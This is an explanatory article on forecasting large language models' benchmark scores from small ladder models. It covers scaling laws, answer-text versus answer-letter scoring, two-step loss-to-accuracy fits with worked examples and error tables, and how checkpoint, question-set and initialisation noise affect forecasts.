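# Forecasting benchmark accuracy from small models: noisy tasks, multiple-choice scoring and the limits of scaling laws

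## What a benchmark forecast is and why some tasks resist it

A benchmark forecast is an estimate of the score a large language model will get on a standard test, made before the model exists. To make one, developers train a set of small models, record how the results improve with size and data, fit a curve to those results and extend the curve to the size of the model they plan to build, called the target model. The small models are called ladder models if they have the same design as the target and learn from the same mix of data. The forecast is within a point or two of the target's actual score on some tests, but off by ten points on others.

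### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a program runs the network over a huge body of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training.

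N and D together give a good estimate of the compute, C, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token. Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 3.95 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations.

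Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, 10% gives 2.3, and 100% gives zero.

Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula for that fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

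$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + AC^{-\alpha}$$

Here C can be compute, model size or the amount of data. $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that the loss cannot go below at any scale, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss approaches it. With the floor subtracted, the losses fall close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is why people feel able to extend it. The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues measured about 0.076 for parameters (using a version without the floor), so doubling a model's size lowers its loss by only 5%, and making it ten times larger lowers the loss by about 16%.

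Most current work uses a version with separate terms for size and data, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. Researchers fit A, B, E, α and β to the known values of N, D and loss for a set of trained models.

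Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to estimate how a developer should divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They then tested the estimate by training Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and outperformed it on a wide range of tests.

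That extrapolation succeeded, but a scaling law is a pattern researchers found in data, and its origin is an open research topic. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law losses even for tiny networks trained on random walks across a graph, where neither the walks nor the graph contains a power law.

### Benchmarks and the two answer formats

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share that a model gets right. Most benchmarks in this field are multiple-choice. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, notes that open-ended tasks such as coding or mathematical reasoning tend to give less useful signal for small models and early in training. Multiple-choice tests also have a known chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with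 two. An accuracy of 55% is therefore well above chance on a four-option test but only slightly above it on a two-option test.

There are two common ways to put a multiple-choice question to a model. Gu and colleagues use this question from a school science test as an example: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

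| Format | What the prompt contains | What the scorer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-text | The question and the word "Answer:", with no options | The probability of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz", each tried in turn as the continuation |
| Answer-letter | The question, the four options with the labels A to D, and the word "Answer:" | The probability of the letters A, B, C and D; the correct one is B |

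In both formats, the candidate with the best score counts as the model's answer. The answer-text format usually needs a correction for length, because a long answer has a lower probability than a short one just from containing more tokens. Papers also call the answer-text format ranked classification (RC), completion or cloze, and they often call the answer-letter format multiple choice (MC). These terms are not yet standard. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the formats across 22 models, uses "cloze-style" and "symbol-based".

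The choice of format can change a score more than a generation of model development does. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a published score of 78.6% on one science benchmark when answers are scored by letter and 60.2% when they are scored by answer text. Small models show the opposite pattern. When Gu and colleagues ran 15 models on that benchmark in both formats, the weakest eight scored near chance with letters but above chance with answer text. These models had some of the knowledge but could not yet handle the letter format. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the ability to use letters began to appear only after about 400 billion training tokens.

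Gu and colleagues therefore recommend running both formats and keeping the better result, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, follows that rule. The rule is sensible for comparing finished models, but it can mislead forecasters because a small model's score and a large model's score on the same benchmark may come from different formats. Forecasters therefore have to state which format they are predicting.

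Eight benchmarks recur in the forecasting literature. The question counts below are for the full test or validation sets.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Chance level | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law | 25% | 14,042 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation of a short description of an everyday activity | 25% | 10,042 |
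| PIQA | Pick the better of two ways to reach a practical physical goal | 50% | 1,838 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer school science questions that simple algorithms could solve | about 25% | 2,376 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer school science questions that defeated those algorithms | about 25% | 1,172 |
| OpenBookQA | Apply elementary science facts, for instance to whether a suit of armor conducts electricity | 25% | 500 |
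| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions | 50% | 3,270 |
| Winogrande | Choose which of two candidates fills a blank in a sentence | 50% | 1,267 |

For a time, only very large models scored well above chance on MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, by having them answer with letters. The three smaller ones, up to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, and the largest, at 175 billion, scored 43.9%. A curve fitted to the three smaller models would have been flat and would not have predicted the largest model's higher score.

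HellaSwag has human-written correct endings and machine-written wrong ones. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) repeatedly replaced the wrong endings that a classifier could spot, until they had a set that people answered correctly over 95% of the time and the best models of 2019 did so less than half the time.

The two ARC sets come from one pool of 7,787 questions written for pupils aged about 8 to 13. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) ran two simple programs on the pool. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that stated the answer, and the other counted how often words occurred together. Questions that both programs got wrong went into ARC-Challenge, and the rest went into ARC-Easy. "Challenge" therefore means hard for those two programs, and both sets cover the same school grades.

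### Who wants the forecasts

Developers have the most direct use for benchmark forecasts. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers can typically train the largest models only once, so they have to settle the design and the data beforehand. Small models let a team try several data mixtures cheaply and choose the one with the best forecast. Benchmark scores matter in that choice because people use them to compare finished models.

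Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, list economists and governments among those who want to anticipate what coming systems can do, so that they can decide on regulation, taxation and safety. They also cite OpenAI's view, from its work on GPT-4, that knowing something of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions on alignment, safety and deployment. A forecast of loss does not meet these needs, because nobody knows what a drop of 0.1 in loss means for the labour market or the risk of misuse. A test score is at least closer to what a model can or cannot do, but it is harder to predict.

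### The same small models, a hit and a miss

The added difficulty depends on the test. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 "ladder" models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. They used the ladder to forecast the accuracy of larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after training on about 4 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took 3.2% of that model's compute. All the scores were in the answer-text format. The researchers first predicted the loss on the correct answers, then used that loss to predict accuracy.

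On MMLU the forecast for the 7B model missed the actual accuracy by 0.6 points. On ARC-Challenge it missed by 10.4 points.

These are absolute errors, in percentage points of accuracy. The relative errors, measured as a share of the actual score, are 1.3% and 16.9%. The two ARC-Challenge figures imply that the model scored about 62% against a forecast of about 51%, so the forecast from the small models was considerably too low. Errors on the other tests fell in between, at 0.8 points on PIQA, 1.2 on HellaSwag, 5.2 on OpenBookQA and 8.0 on ARC-Easy. A second target, with 13 billion parameters, had similar errors of 0.3 points on MMLU and 11.1 on ARC-Challenge. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both forecasts came from the same ladder and the same fitted curves.

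No obvious difference between the tests explains the gap. MMLU and ARC-Challenge both have four options per question. MMLU covers a far wider range of material, much of it at a professional level, so a reader might well have expected ARC-Challenge, which tests school science, to be easier to forecast.

A forecast could miss by this much because the scores are noisy, the scoring rule discards information, or the curve fitted to small models does not hold for larger ones.

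Noise is the most familiar reason that some tasks are hard to forecast. A model's accuracy moves up and down from one checkpoint to the next, even late in training when the model is barely changing. On a small test, a few changed answers can shift the score noticeably. Some of this noise carries over to the curve fitted to the scores, and the target model's own score is noisy too. Bhagia and colleagues report that tests with larger forecast errors also tended to have more variable results across checkpoints, so noise is an obvious possible cause.

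Accuracy measures only whether the model gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a model gives "iron" 40% of the probability across the four materials. If the other three have 20% each, the answer counts as correct. If "magma" has 45%, the answer counts as wrong, even though "iron" still has 40%. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, because a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change as models grow, as well as that of the right one. Accuracy also hides progress, because "iron" can rise from 5% to 35% without changing the score as long as "magma" stays ahead.

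The choice of curve also makes the forecast uncertain. The largest run in the ladder used about one eightieth of the 7B target's compute, and over a gap that wide, several curves that fit the small models closely can give different predictions for the target. Scaling research has already had one dispute of this kind, over loss alone. Kaplan and colleagues found very regular trends, and their curves fitted the data well. Those curves implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow equally, by a little over three times each. They traced the difference partly to the earlier team's use of one training schedule for runs of every length. They also saw a slight bend in the trend, which the earlier team's smaller models were less suited to reveal.

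Noise and systematic error need different remedies. Averaging over several checkpoints or adding questions to the test reduces noise. A systematic error is one that persists however much the forecaster averages, such as the error from fitting a curve of the wrong shape. A forecast can have both, so a large error on a test with noisy scores does not by itself show that the noise caused the error.

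## Fitting a forecast from small models

The ladder method of Bhagia and colleagues predicts a model's accuracy from its size and training data in two steps. Step 1 predicts the task loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct answers. Step 2 converts that loss into accuracy. Each step has its own fitted curve, so an error in the forecast can come from either curve or both.

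### Training the ladder

Researchers often simplify Hoffmann and colleagues' findings to a rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, called the Chinchilla amount. Bhagia and colleagues trained each of the ladder's four model sizes on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that amount.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Multiple of the Chinchilla amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190M | 190 million | 3.8 to 38 billion | 1 to 10 |
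| 370M | 371 million | 7.4 to 74 billion | 1 to 10 |
| 760M | 758 million | 15 to 152 billion | 1 to 10 |
| 1.3B | 1.28 billion | 26 to 256 billion | 1 to 10 |
| 7B target | 6.89 billion | 3.95 trillion | about 28 |
| 13B target | 13.2 billion | 5 trillion | about 19 |

The forecast extrapolates in both model size and training data, since the 7B target is about five times larger than the largest ladder model and is trained on 15 times as much data as the longest ladder run. Compute is very unevenly distributed within the ladder, with the longest run of the 1.3B model using 38% of the total by the 6ND rule.

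The ladder and target models also have to match in their learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, and this has a large effect on the final result. In the ladder, the rate fell to 10% of its peak by the end of every run. The 7B target's schedule was planned for 5 trillion tokens, but its first training stage stopped at 3.9 trillion, before the rate had come all the way down. To match the ladder, the researchers trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate to 10% of the peak. Both targets are OLMo 2 models after the first stage of pretraining, so the forecasts do not apply to the final released versions, which went through a second stage.

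The researchers made forecasts for eight tasks, with five solved examples in each prompt. Six of the tasks are in the table of benchmarks above. The other two are CommonsenseQA, which has 1,221 questions about everyday knowledge, and Social IQa, which has 1,954 questions about social situations. They left out BoolQ and Winogrande because the ladder models' results on these did not improve steadily with scale. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the average errors below cover only tasks on which the ladder models did improve steadily.

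### Step 1: from size and data to task loss

Task loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes, expressed in bits per byte. In one HellaSwag question, a woman is trying to bathe a dog, and in the correct ending she gets it wet before it runs away again. The loss depends only on the probability of that ending, not on those of the three wrong ones. At 0.75 bits per byte, a 20-character answer has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes the loss depend less on how each model splits text into tokens.

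Bhagia and colleagues assume that task loss follows the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed for general loss, which has a size term, a data term and a floor. They fit the five constants separately for each task. Each fit uses 16 data points, one for each ladder model, and each point is the average task loss over that model's last five checkpoints. They minimise the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and actual values. Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so one outlying model distorts the curve less than under ordinary least squares.

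The curves fit the ladder closely, with average errors between 0.2% and 1.2% depending on the task. However, a close fit did not reliably indicate an accurate forecast. The fitting error was almost the same on MMLU (0.46%) and ARC-Challenge (0.48%), but the predicted loss for the 7B target was off by 1.3% on MMLU and 7.0% on ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Easy it was off by 13.3%.

### Step 2: from task loss to accuracy

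A weak model has a high task loss and scores near chance. As the loss falls, accuracy rises, and it levels off as it approaches 100%. Bhagia and colleagues describe this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that Meta's Llama 3 team had used for the same purpose:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

Here b is the accuracy that the curve approaches at very low loss, and a + b is the accuracy it approaches at very high loss. The constant a is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, where the curve is steepest, and k sets the steepness. On several tasks the fitted value of a + b is close to chance accuracy, although the fit doesn't require this. It is 26% for MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 54% for PIQA, where chance is 50%.

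Step 2 uses about 1,400 checkpoints from all stages of the 16 runs, far more data than step 1. Using unfinished checkpoints is justified only if models with the same task loss have about the same accuracy, however their size and training differ. In the ladder, checkpoints from models of different sizes fell on a shared curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for general text loss, even across different network designs, but only while the pretraining data mix stays fixed. If a developer changes the mix, the old curve may no longer hold.

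Before fitting, the researchers replaced each loss and each accuracy with a moving average over five checkpoints of the same run, to smooth out short-term changes. They also discarded the first 10% of every run, where the results are especially noisy. Because neighbouring averages share most of their checkpoints, the 1,400 points contain much less independent information than 1,400 independent measurements would.

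They then added one artificial point, at a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%. A model with zero loss gives the correct answer a probability of 1, so it must get every question right. On tasks where the ladder's scores are very noisy or barely above chance, this point helps prevent the fit from producing a curve that makes no sense at low loss. It cannot determine how steeply accuracy rises between the ladder's scores and 100%, and the target's score lies in that gap.

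*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises logistic curves of this kind as too rigid, because they assume that average loss on ordinary text is enough to predict accuracy on every task and that the relation always has the same S-shape. Bhagia and colleagues' method uses a separate loss for each task, which avoids the first assumption but not the second. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same two steps with less smoothing. It fits the sigmoid only to the final checkpoints of trained models, which gives fewer points but avoids the overlap between neighbouring averages.

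### Working the MMLU forecast by hand

Bhagia and colleagues print the constants for every task, so a reader can repeat the forecast with a calculator. For the 7B target on MMLU, step 1 gives:

$$L = \frac{38.07}{(6.89\times10^{9})^{0.23}} + \frac{100.09}{(3.95\times10^{12})^{0.24}} + 0.45 \approx 0.208 + 0.095 + 0.45 = 0.753$$

Step 2 turns this loss into accuracy:

$$\text{Acc} = 1.00 - \frac{0.74}{1+e^{-4.83(0.753-0.62)}} \approx 0.515$$

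The result is 51.5%, about 3 points above the researchers' forecast of 48.4%. Rounding could explain the difference. The exponents printed as 0.23 and 0.24 could be as low as 0.225 and 0.235. Using those two values and leaving everything else unchanged gives a loss of 0.79 and an accuracy of 48.4%. Small changes in an exponent matter this much because N and D are so large. Curves like this need more decimal places when they are published or reused.

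Of the 0.753 bits per byte in step 1, 0.208 is due to the model's limited size and 0.095 to its limited training. Doubling the parameters would raise the hand-calculated accuracy by about 2.5 points, compared with about 1.2 points for doubling the tokens, which would take the same amount of compute.

The loss floor of 0.45 limits the forecast to about 77% accuracy, the sigmoid's value at that loss. According to these two curves, no model of this design trained on this data mix could score higher on MMLU in the answer-text format, however large. The ladder provides little evidence for or against such a limit, since its largest model scored only about 36%.

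### How step 2 magnifies an error in the loss

A mistake in the predicted loss carries over to accuracy in proportion to the slope of the sigmoid. Writing s for 1/(1 + e^(−k(L−L₀))), the slope is:

$$\frac{d\,\text{Acc}}{dL} = a\,k\,s\,(1-s)$$

The curve is steepest at L₀, where s is one half and the slope formula reduces to ak/4. An error of 0.01 bits per byte changes predicted accuracy by about 0.8 points near the MMLU forecast and by about 2.3 points at the steepest part of the HellaSwag curve. The 7B forecast for HellaSwag lies past that point, where the curve is flattening, and the same error changes it by about 1.6 points.

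HellaSwag was still easy to forecast, because step 1's loss prediction was off by only 0.3%. For CommonsenseQA, step 1 underestimated the 7B target's loss by 11.7%, or about 0.1 bits per byte, but the curve for that task is so flat that a change of 0.01 bits per byte shifts the predicted accuracy by only about 0.4 points. The final forecast was 3.1 points too high.

Bhagia and colleagues also ran step 2 on the target's actual loss to separate the error from each step. The 7B target scored 61.9% on ARC-Challenge. With the actual loss, step 2 predicts about 57%, which is 4.7 points too low. Step 1 had overestimated the loss, which lowered the prediction by another 5.7 points, for a total error of 10.4 points. A perfect loss forecast would therefore have removed only about half of the error.

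On Social IQa, the errors in the two steps partly cancelled. Given the 7B target's actual loss, step 2 predicts an accuracy 2.8 points too high. Step 1 overestimated the loss, which lowered the forecast by 4.0 points and left it 1.2 points too low. This counts as one of the successful forecasts, but both steps had larger errors than the final forecast. The same thing happened on PIQA to a lesser extent.

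The step 1 fit for ARC-Easy has a problem that is not visible in the final score. The fitted floor is 0.56 bits per byte, and the printed constants give a forecast of about 0.61 for the 7B target. That forecast was 13.3% too high, so the actual loss must have been about 0.53 or 0.54. This is below the floor, so the fitted curve could not have reached the right value at any scale. Noise in the 16 data points or a formula of the wrong shape could have made the fitted floor too high.

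### Results for the two targets

The table gives the forecasts made by chaining both steps. Errors are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Task | 7B actual | 7B forecast | 7B error | 13B actual | 13B forecast | 13B error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.0 | 48.4 | −0.6 | 51.6 | 51.3 | −0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 81.3 | 82.5 | +1.2 | 83.2 | 85.3 | +2.1 |
| PIQA | 82.0 | 81.2 | −0.8 | 83.0 | 82.1 | −0.9 |
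| Social IQa | 59.9 | 58.7 | −1.2 | 61.6 | 59.9 | −1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 75.7 | +3.1 | 74.1 | 77.6 | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 49.4 | 44.2 | −5.2 | 48.6 | 44.9 | −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.6 | 76.6 | −8.0 | 87.2 | 77.2 | −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9 | 51.5 | −10.4 | 63.8 | 52.7 | −11.1 |
| Average, ignoring sign | | | 3.8 | | | 4.2 |

Bhagia and colleagues describe the forecasts in the first four rows as within 2 points for both targets, though the HellaSwag error for the 13B model is slightly larger, at 2.1 points. On the other four tasks, the error averages 6.9 points over both targets.

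On each task, the forecasts for both models err in the same direction, which is expected because they come from the same curves. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, too few to resolve small differences between models. The 13B model scored 0.8 points lower than the 7B model, a difference of four answers.

### Other ways to build the forecast

A simpler version of step 1 replaces size and data with compute alone, using L(C) = A/C^α + E. This formula predicts the same loss for a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly if they use the same compute, though their losses can differ. Bhagia and colleagues compared the two versions on the loss forecast only. The compute version fitted the ladder less closely on every task, and it raised the error for the 7B target's loss on MMLU from 1.3% to 4.3%. However, it lowered the error on ARC-Challenge from 7.0% to 2.4% and on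 ARC-Easy from 13.3% to 5.3%. Its average error over the eight tasks was slightly lower than the main version's, at 4.4% against 5.2%. The case for using N and D therefore depends on the argument about long training runs and on the MMLU result, since the average does not support it.

In another version, the researchers kept both steps but used loss on C4, a collection of general web text, as the intermediate feature instead of task loss, so that a single loss curve served every task. They also tried removing the intermediate feature by putting the formula from step 1 inside the sigmoid and fitting accuracy directly to N and D. The table shows the relative error in accuracy for the 7B target, then the 13B target.

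| Task | Task loss, two steps | C4 loss, two steps | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% / 0.7% | 2.2% / 5.0% | 5.6% / 7.1% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% / 2.5% | 4.5% / 5.7% | 0.5% / 0.8% |
| PIQA | 1.0% / 1.1% | 0.7% / 1.5% | 0.7% / 0.6% |
| Social IQa | 2.0% / 2.7% | 6.2% / 7.6% | 5.4% / 6.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% / 4.7% | 5.8% / 7.0% | 5.1% / 6.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% / 7.8% | 2.0% / 10.4% | 9.0% / 4.7% |
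| ARC-Easy | 9.4% / 11.4% | 1.2% / 1.9% | 6.1% / 7.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.9% / 17.5% | 1.4% / 3.9% | 21.7% / 22.6% |
| Average | 5.9% / 6.1% | 3.0% / 5.4% | 6.8% / 7.1% |

C4 loss has the lowest average error for both targets, mainly because it nearly removes the large errors on the ARC tasks. Bhagia and colleagues nevertheless chose task loss because it worked best on MMLU, the task they cared about most. That priority is defensible, but they compared the designs on the same two targets they used to report the method's accuracy. A forecaster with a new target has to choose a design before seeing the errors, so the reported MMLU errors are probably somewhat lower than the procedure would produce in ordinary use. The researchers also tried an intermediate feature that accounts for the wrong answers, but its average error was higher than that of task loss.

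The one-step version has seven constants and only the 16 final results to fit them to, because the intermediate checkpoints come from unfinished runs and cannot be used. On CommonsenseQA the fit failed, producing a curve on which model size made no difference. On HellaSwag and PIQA, it was more accurate than the two-step method for both targets. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) later found that direct fits predicted better than two-step ones in its experiments, so the ladder results do not settle which approach is better in general.

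### Ladder size and distance to the target

A ladder of small models that uses less compute usually gives a less accurate forecast. Bhagia and colleagues started with the smallest run and added the others in order of compute, repeating the forecast for the 7B target each time. With a ladder that used 0.1% of the target's compute, the relative error on MMLU was about 12%, or roughly 6 percentage points. With the full ladder, which used 3.2%, the relative error was 1.3%.

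Adding larger models to the ladder lowered the forecast error on most tasks, whereas adding longer runs of the same models made little consistent difference. The researchers recommend using a fixed amount of compute to train a wider range of model sizes rather than to train for longer, although they still advise training some models beyond the Chinchilla amount.

Forecasting a larger model has a similar effect to shrinking the ladder. The 13B model took about 2.4 times as much compute to train as the 7B model, and forecasts for it were worse on six of the eight tasks, although the average error rose by only 0.4 points.

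Contrary to the general pattern, some of the smaller ladders predicted the 7B target's scores on the two ARC tasks with slightly less error than the full ladder, even though the full ladder included models closer to the target. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that variation in the scores between checkpoints may be the cause.

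## Measuring how noisy a task is

Variation between checkpoints is only one reason a score could have come out differently. The benchmark's creators could have picked other questions, and the developers could have started training from different random weights or shuffled the text differently. These sources of variation differ in size, and they don't all affect a forecast.

| Source of variation | What changes | How to measure it |
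|---|---|---|
| Finite question set | Which questions happen to be in the benchmark | Calculate it from the score and the number of questions |
| Successive checkpoints | The moment near the end of training when the developer takes the score | Score the last several checkpoints of one run |
| Initialisation | The random values that the parameters start from | Train several models that differ only in these values |
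| Data order | The order in which the model sees the training text | Train several models on the same text, shuffled differently |
| Prompt and scoring set-up | The wording, the solved examples and the answer format | Score one checkpoint under each set-up |
| Answer sampling | The random choices a model makes as it writes out an answer | Have one checkpoint answer each question several times |

Answer sampling adds noise only on tests where the model writes its own answer. Both multiple-choice formats compute the score from the model's probabilities, so scoring the same checkpoint again gives the same result.

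### The finite set of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The standard error is then the typical distance between a model's score on the benchmark and its accuracy on the whole population. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, it is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

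At 50% accuracy, the standard error on OpenBookQA's 500 questions is √(0.25/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. On MMLU's 14,042 questions it is 0.4 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which is about 4.4 points on OpenBookQA and 0.8 points on MMLU. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

These intervals are too narrow on very small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at the extremes, giving a standard error of zero when a model gets every question right on a 20-question test. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval.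 The simple formula is good enough for a benchmark of 500 questions or more, but MMLU has only about 250 questions per subject, so single-subject scores need more care.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a similar effect with school maths problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates were used for ten problems each.

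### When every model answers the same questions

The standard error describes how much a score might change if someone rebuilt the benchmark with new questions of the same kind. In a forecast, though, the ladder models and the target usually answer the same questions. If OpenBookQA's questions happen to be easy, every model scores a little higher, and a curve fitted to the ladder's scores already includes that effect. The 2.2-point standard error is therefore not an error bar for an OpenBookQA forecast.

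The same reasoning applies when a developer compares two models, A and B. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is smaller for the difference between their scores when both answer the same questions:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to score low on the same questions. In Miller's example, the two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, and using the same questions for both lowers the variance of the difference by a third.

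Shared questions don't remove the problem entirely. A small benchmark may happen to contain unusually many questions that only models larger than those in the ladder learn to answer. A curve fitted to the ladder would then be misleading, however precisely the forecaster measured each point.

The full standard error applies again when someone uses the score to make a claim about a general ability, such as knowledge of elementary science. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that people care about the general ability on most tests. A forecast of 50% on OpenBookQA could be exactly right for the test's 500 questions and still be a few points off for elementary science questions in general.

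### Checkpoint noise

Checkpoint noise is the standard deviation of a task's score over the last n checkpoints of one training run. Dividing it by the mean score gives relative checkpoint noise:

$$\text{Relative noise} = \frac{1}{\bar{m}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar{m})^2}$$

Here mᵢ is the score at the i-th of these checkpoints and m̄ is their mean. The measurement requires extra scoring but no extra training.

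Bhagia and colleagues measured it over the last ten checkpoints of their longest ladder run, a 1.3B model trained on ten times the Chinchilla amount of data. The table compares their results for accuracy with the standard error from the question set, calculated with the formula above at the accuracy the model reached.

| Task | Standard error from questions (points) | Checkpoint noise (points) | Relative checkpoint noise |
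|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.8 | 1.86 | 2.86% |
| OpenBookQA | 2.2 | 0.95 | 2.51% |
| Winogrande | 1.4 | 0.48 | 0.77% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.61% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 0.40 | 1.00% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.55% |
| Social IQa | 1.1 | 0.32 | 0.61% |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.31% |
| HellaSwag | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25% |
| MMLU | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.28% |

On nine of the ten tasks, checkpoint noise is less than half the standard error. The exception is BoolQ, which has a standard error of 0.8 points but whose score varied by 1.9 points from checkpoint to checkpoint, equivalent to about 60 of its 3,270 questions. Its size alone would have suggested that it was one of the steadier tasks.

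A likely reason is that every BoolQ question has the same two answers, yes and no. If the model becomes slightly more likely to answer "yes" from one checkpoint to the next, its answers can flip together on many questions where the two options had similar scores. Each OpenBookQA question has its own options, so changes on different questions are more likely to cancel out.

Relative noise allows comparisons between tasks and between accuracy and loss, but it exaggerates the noise where scores are low. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge have almost the same noise in percentage points. Relative noise is higher for ARC-Challenge only because the model scored about 40% on it and about 70% on ARC-Easy.

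The two-step forecast uses both task loss and accuracy, and each has its own checkpoint noise. On OpenBookQA, the relative noise was 0.34% for loss and 2.51% for accuracy, so the first step had much steadier data than the second. On BoolQ, both were noisy, at 1.76% for loss and 2.86% for accuracy.

### Comparison with repeated training runs

Checkpoint noise would be of limited use if it were only weakly related to the variation between separate training runs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this relationship in *Signal and Noise* by training 20 models of about 1 billion parameters on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Ten differed only in initialisation and ten only in data order.

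For each run, the researchers averaged a task's score over the last 20 checkpoints to smooth out checkpoint noise. They used the standard deviation of these averages across ten runs to measure initialisation noise or data-order noise. They also measured the noise over a whole run by averaging the size of the change between consecutive checkpoints and subtracting the part due to steady improvement.

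They then compared each measure with checkpoint noise across tasks. The R² was 0.82 for initialisation noise, 0.86 for data-order noise and 0.95 for whole-run noise. R² is the share of the variation between tasks that a straight line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. The whole-run result is the least surprising, because the final checkpoints are part of the same run.

These results support using checkpoint noise to identify noisy tasks. They don't show that checkpoint noise is as large as the other kinds of noise, since two measures can have a high R² even if one is always twice the other. The experiment also covers only one model size.

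In an earlier study, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the initialisation. They scored 21 checkpoints of each model on 13 benchmarks, took the standard deviation across the ten models at each checkpoint and averaged it over the 21 checkpoints. The table shows some of the results beside the standard error from the question set, which is their 95% interval divided by 1.96.

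| Benchmark | Questions | Variation between initialisations (points) | Standard error from questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
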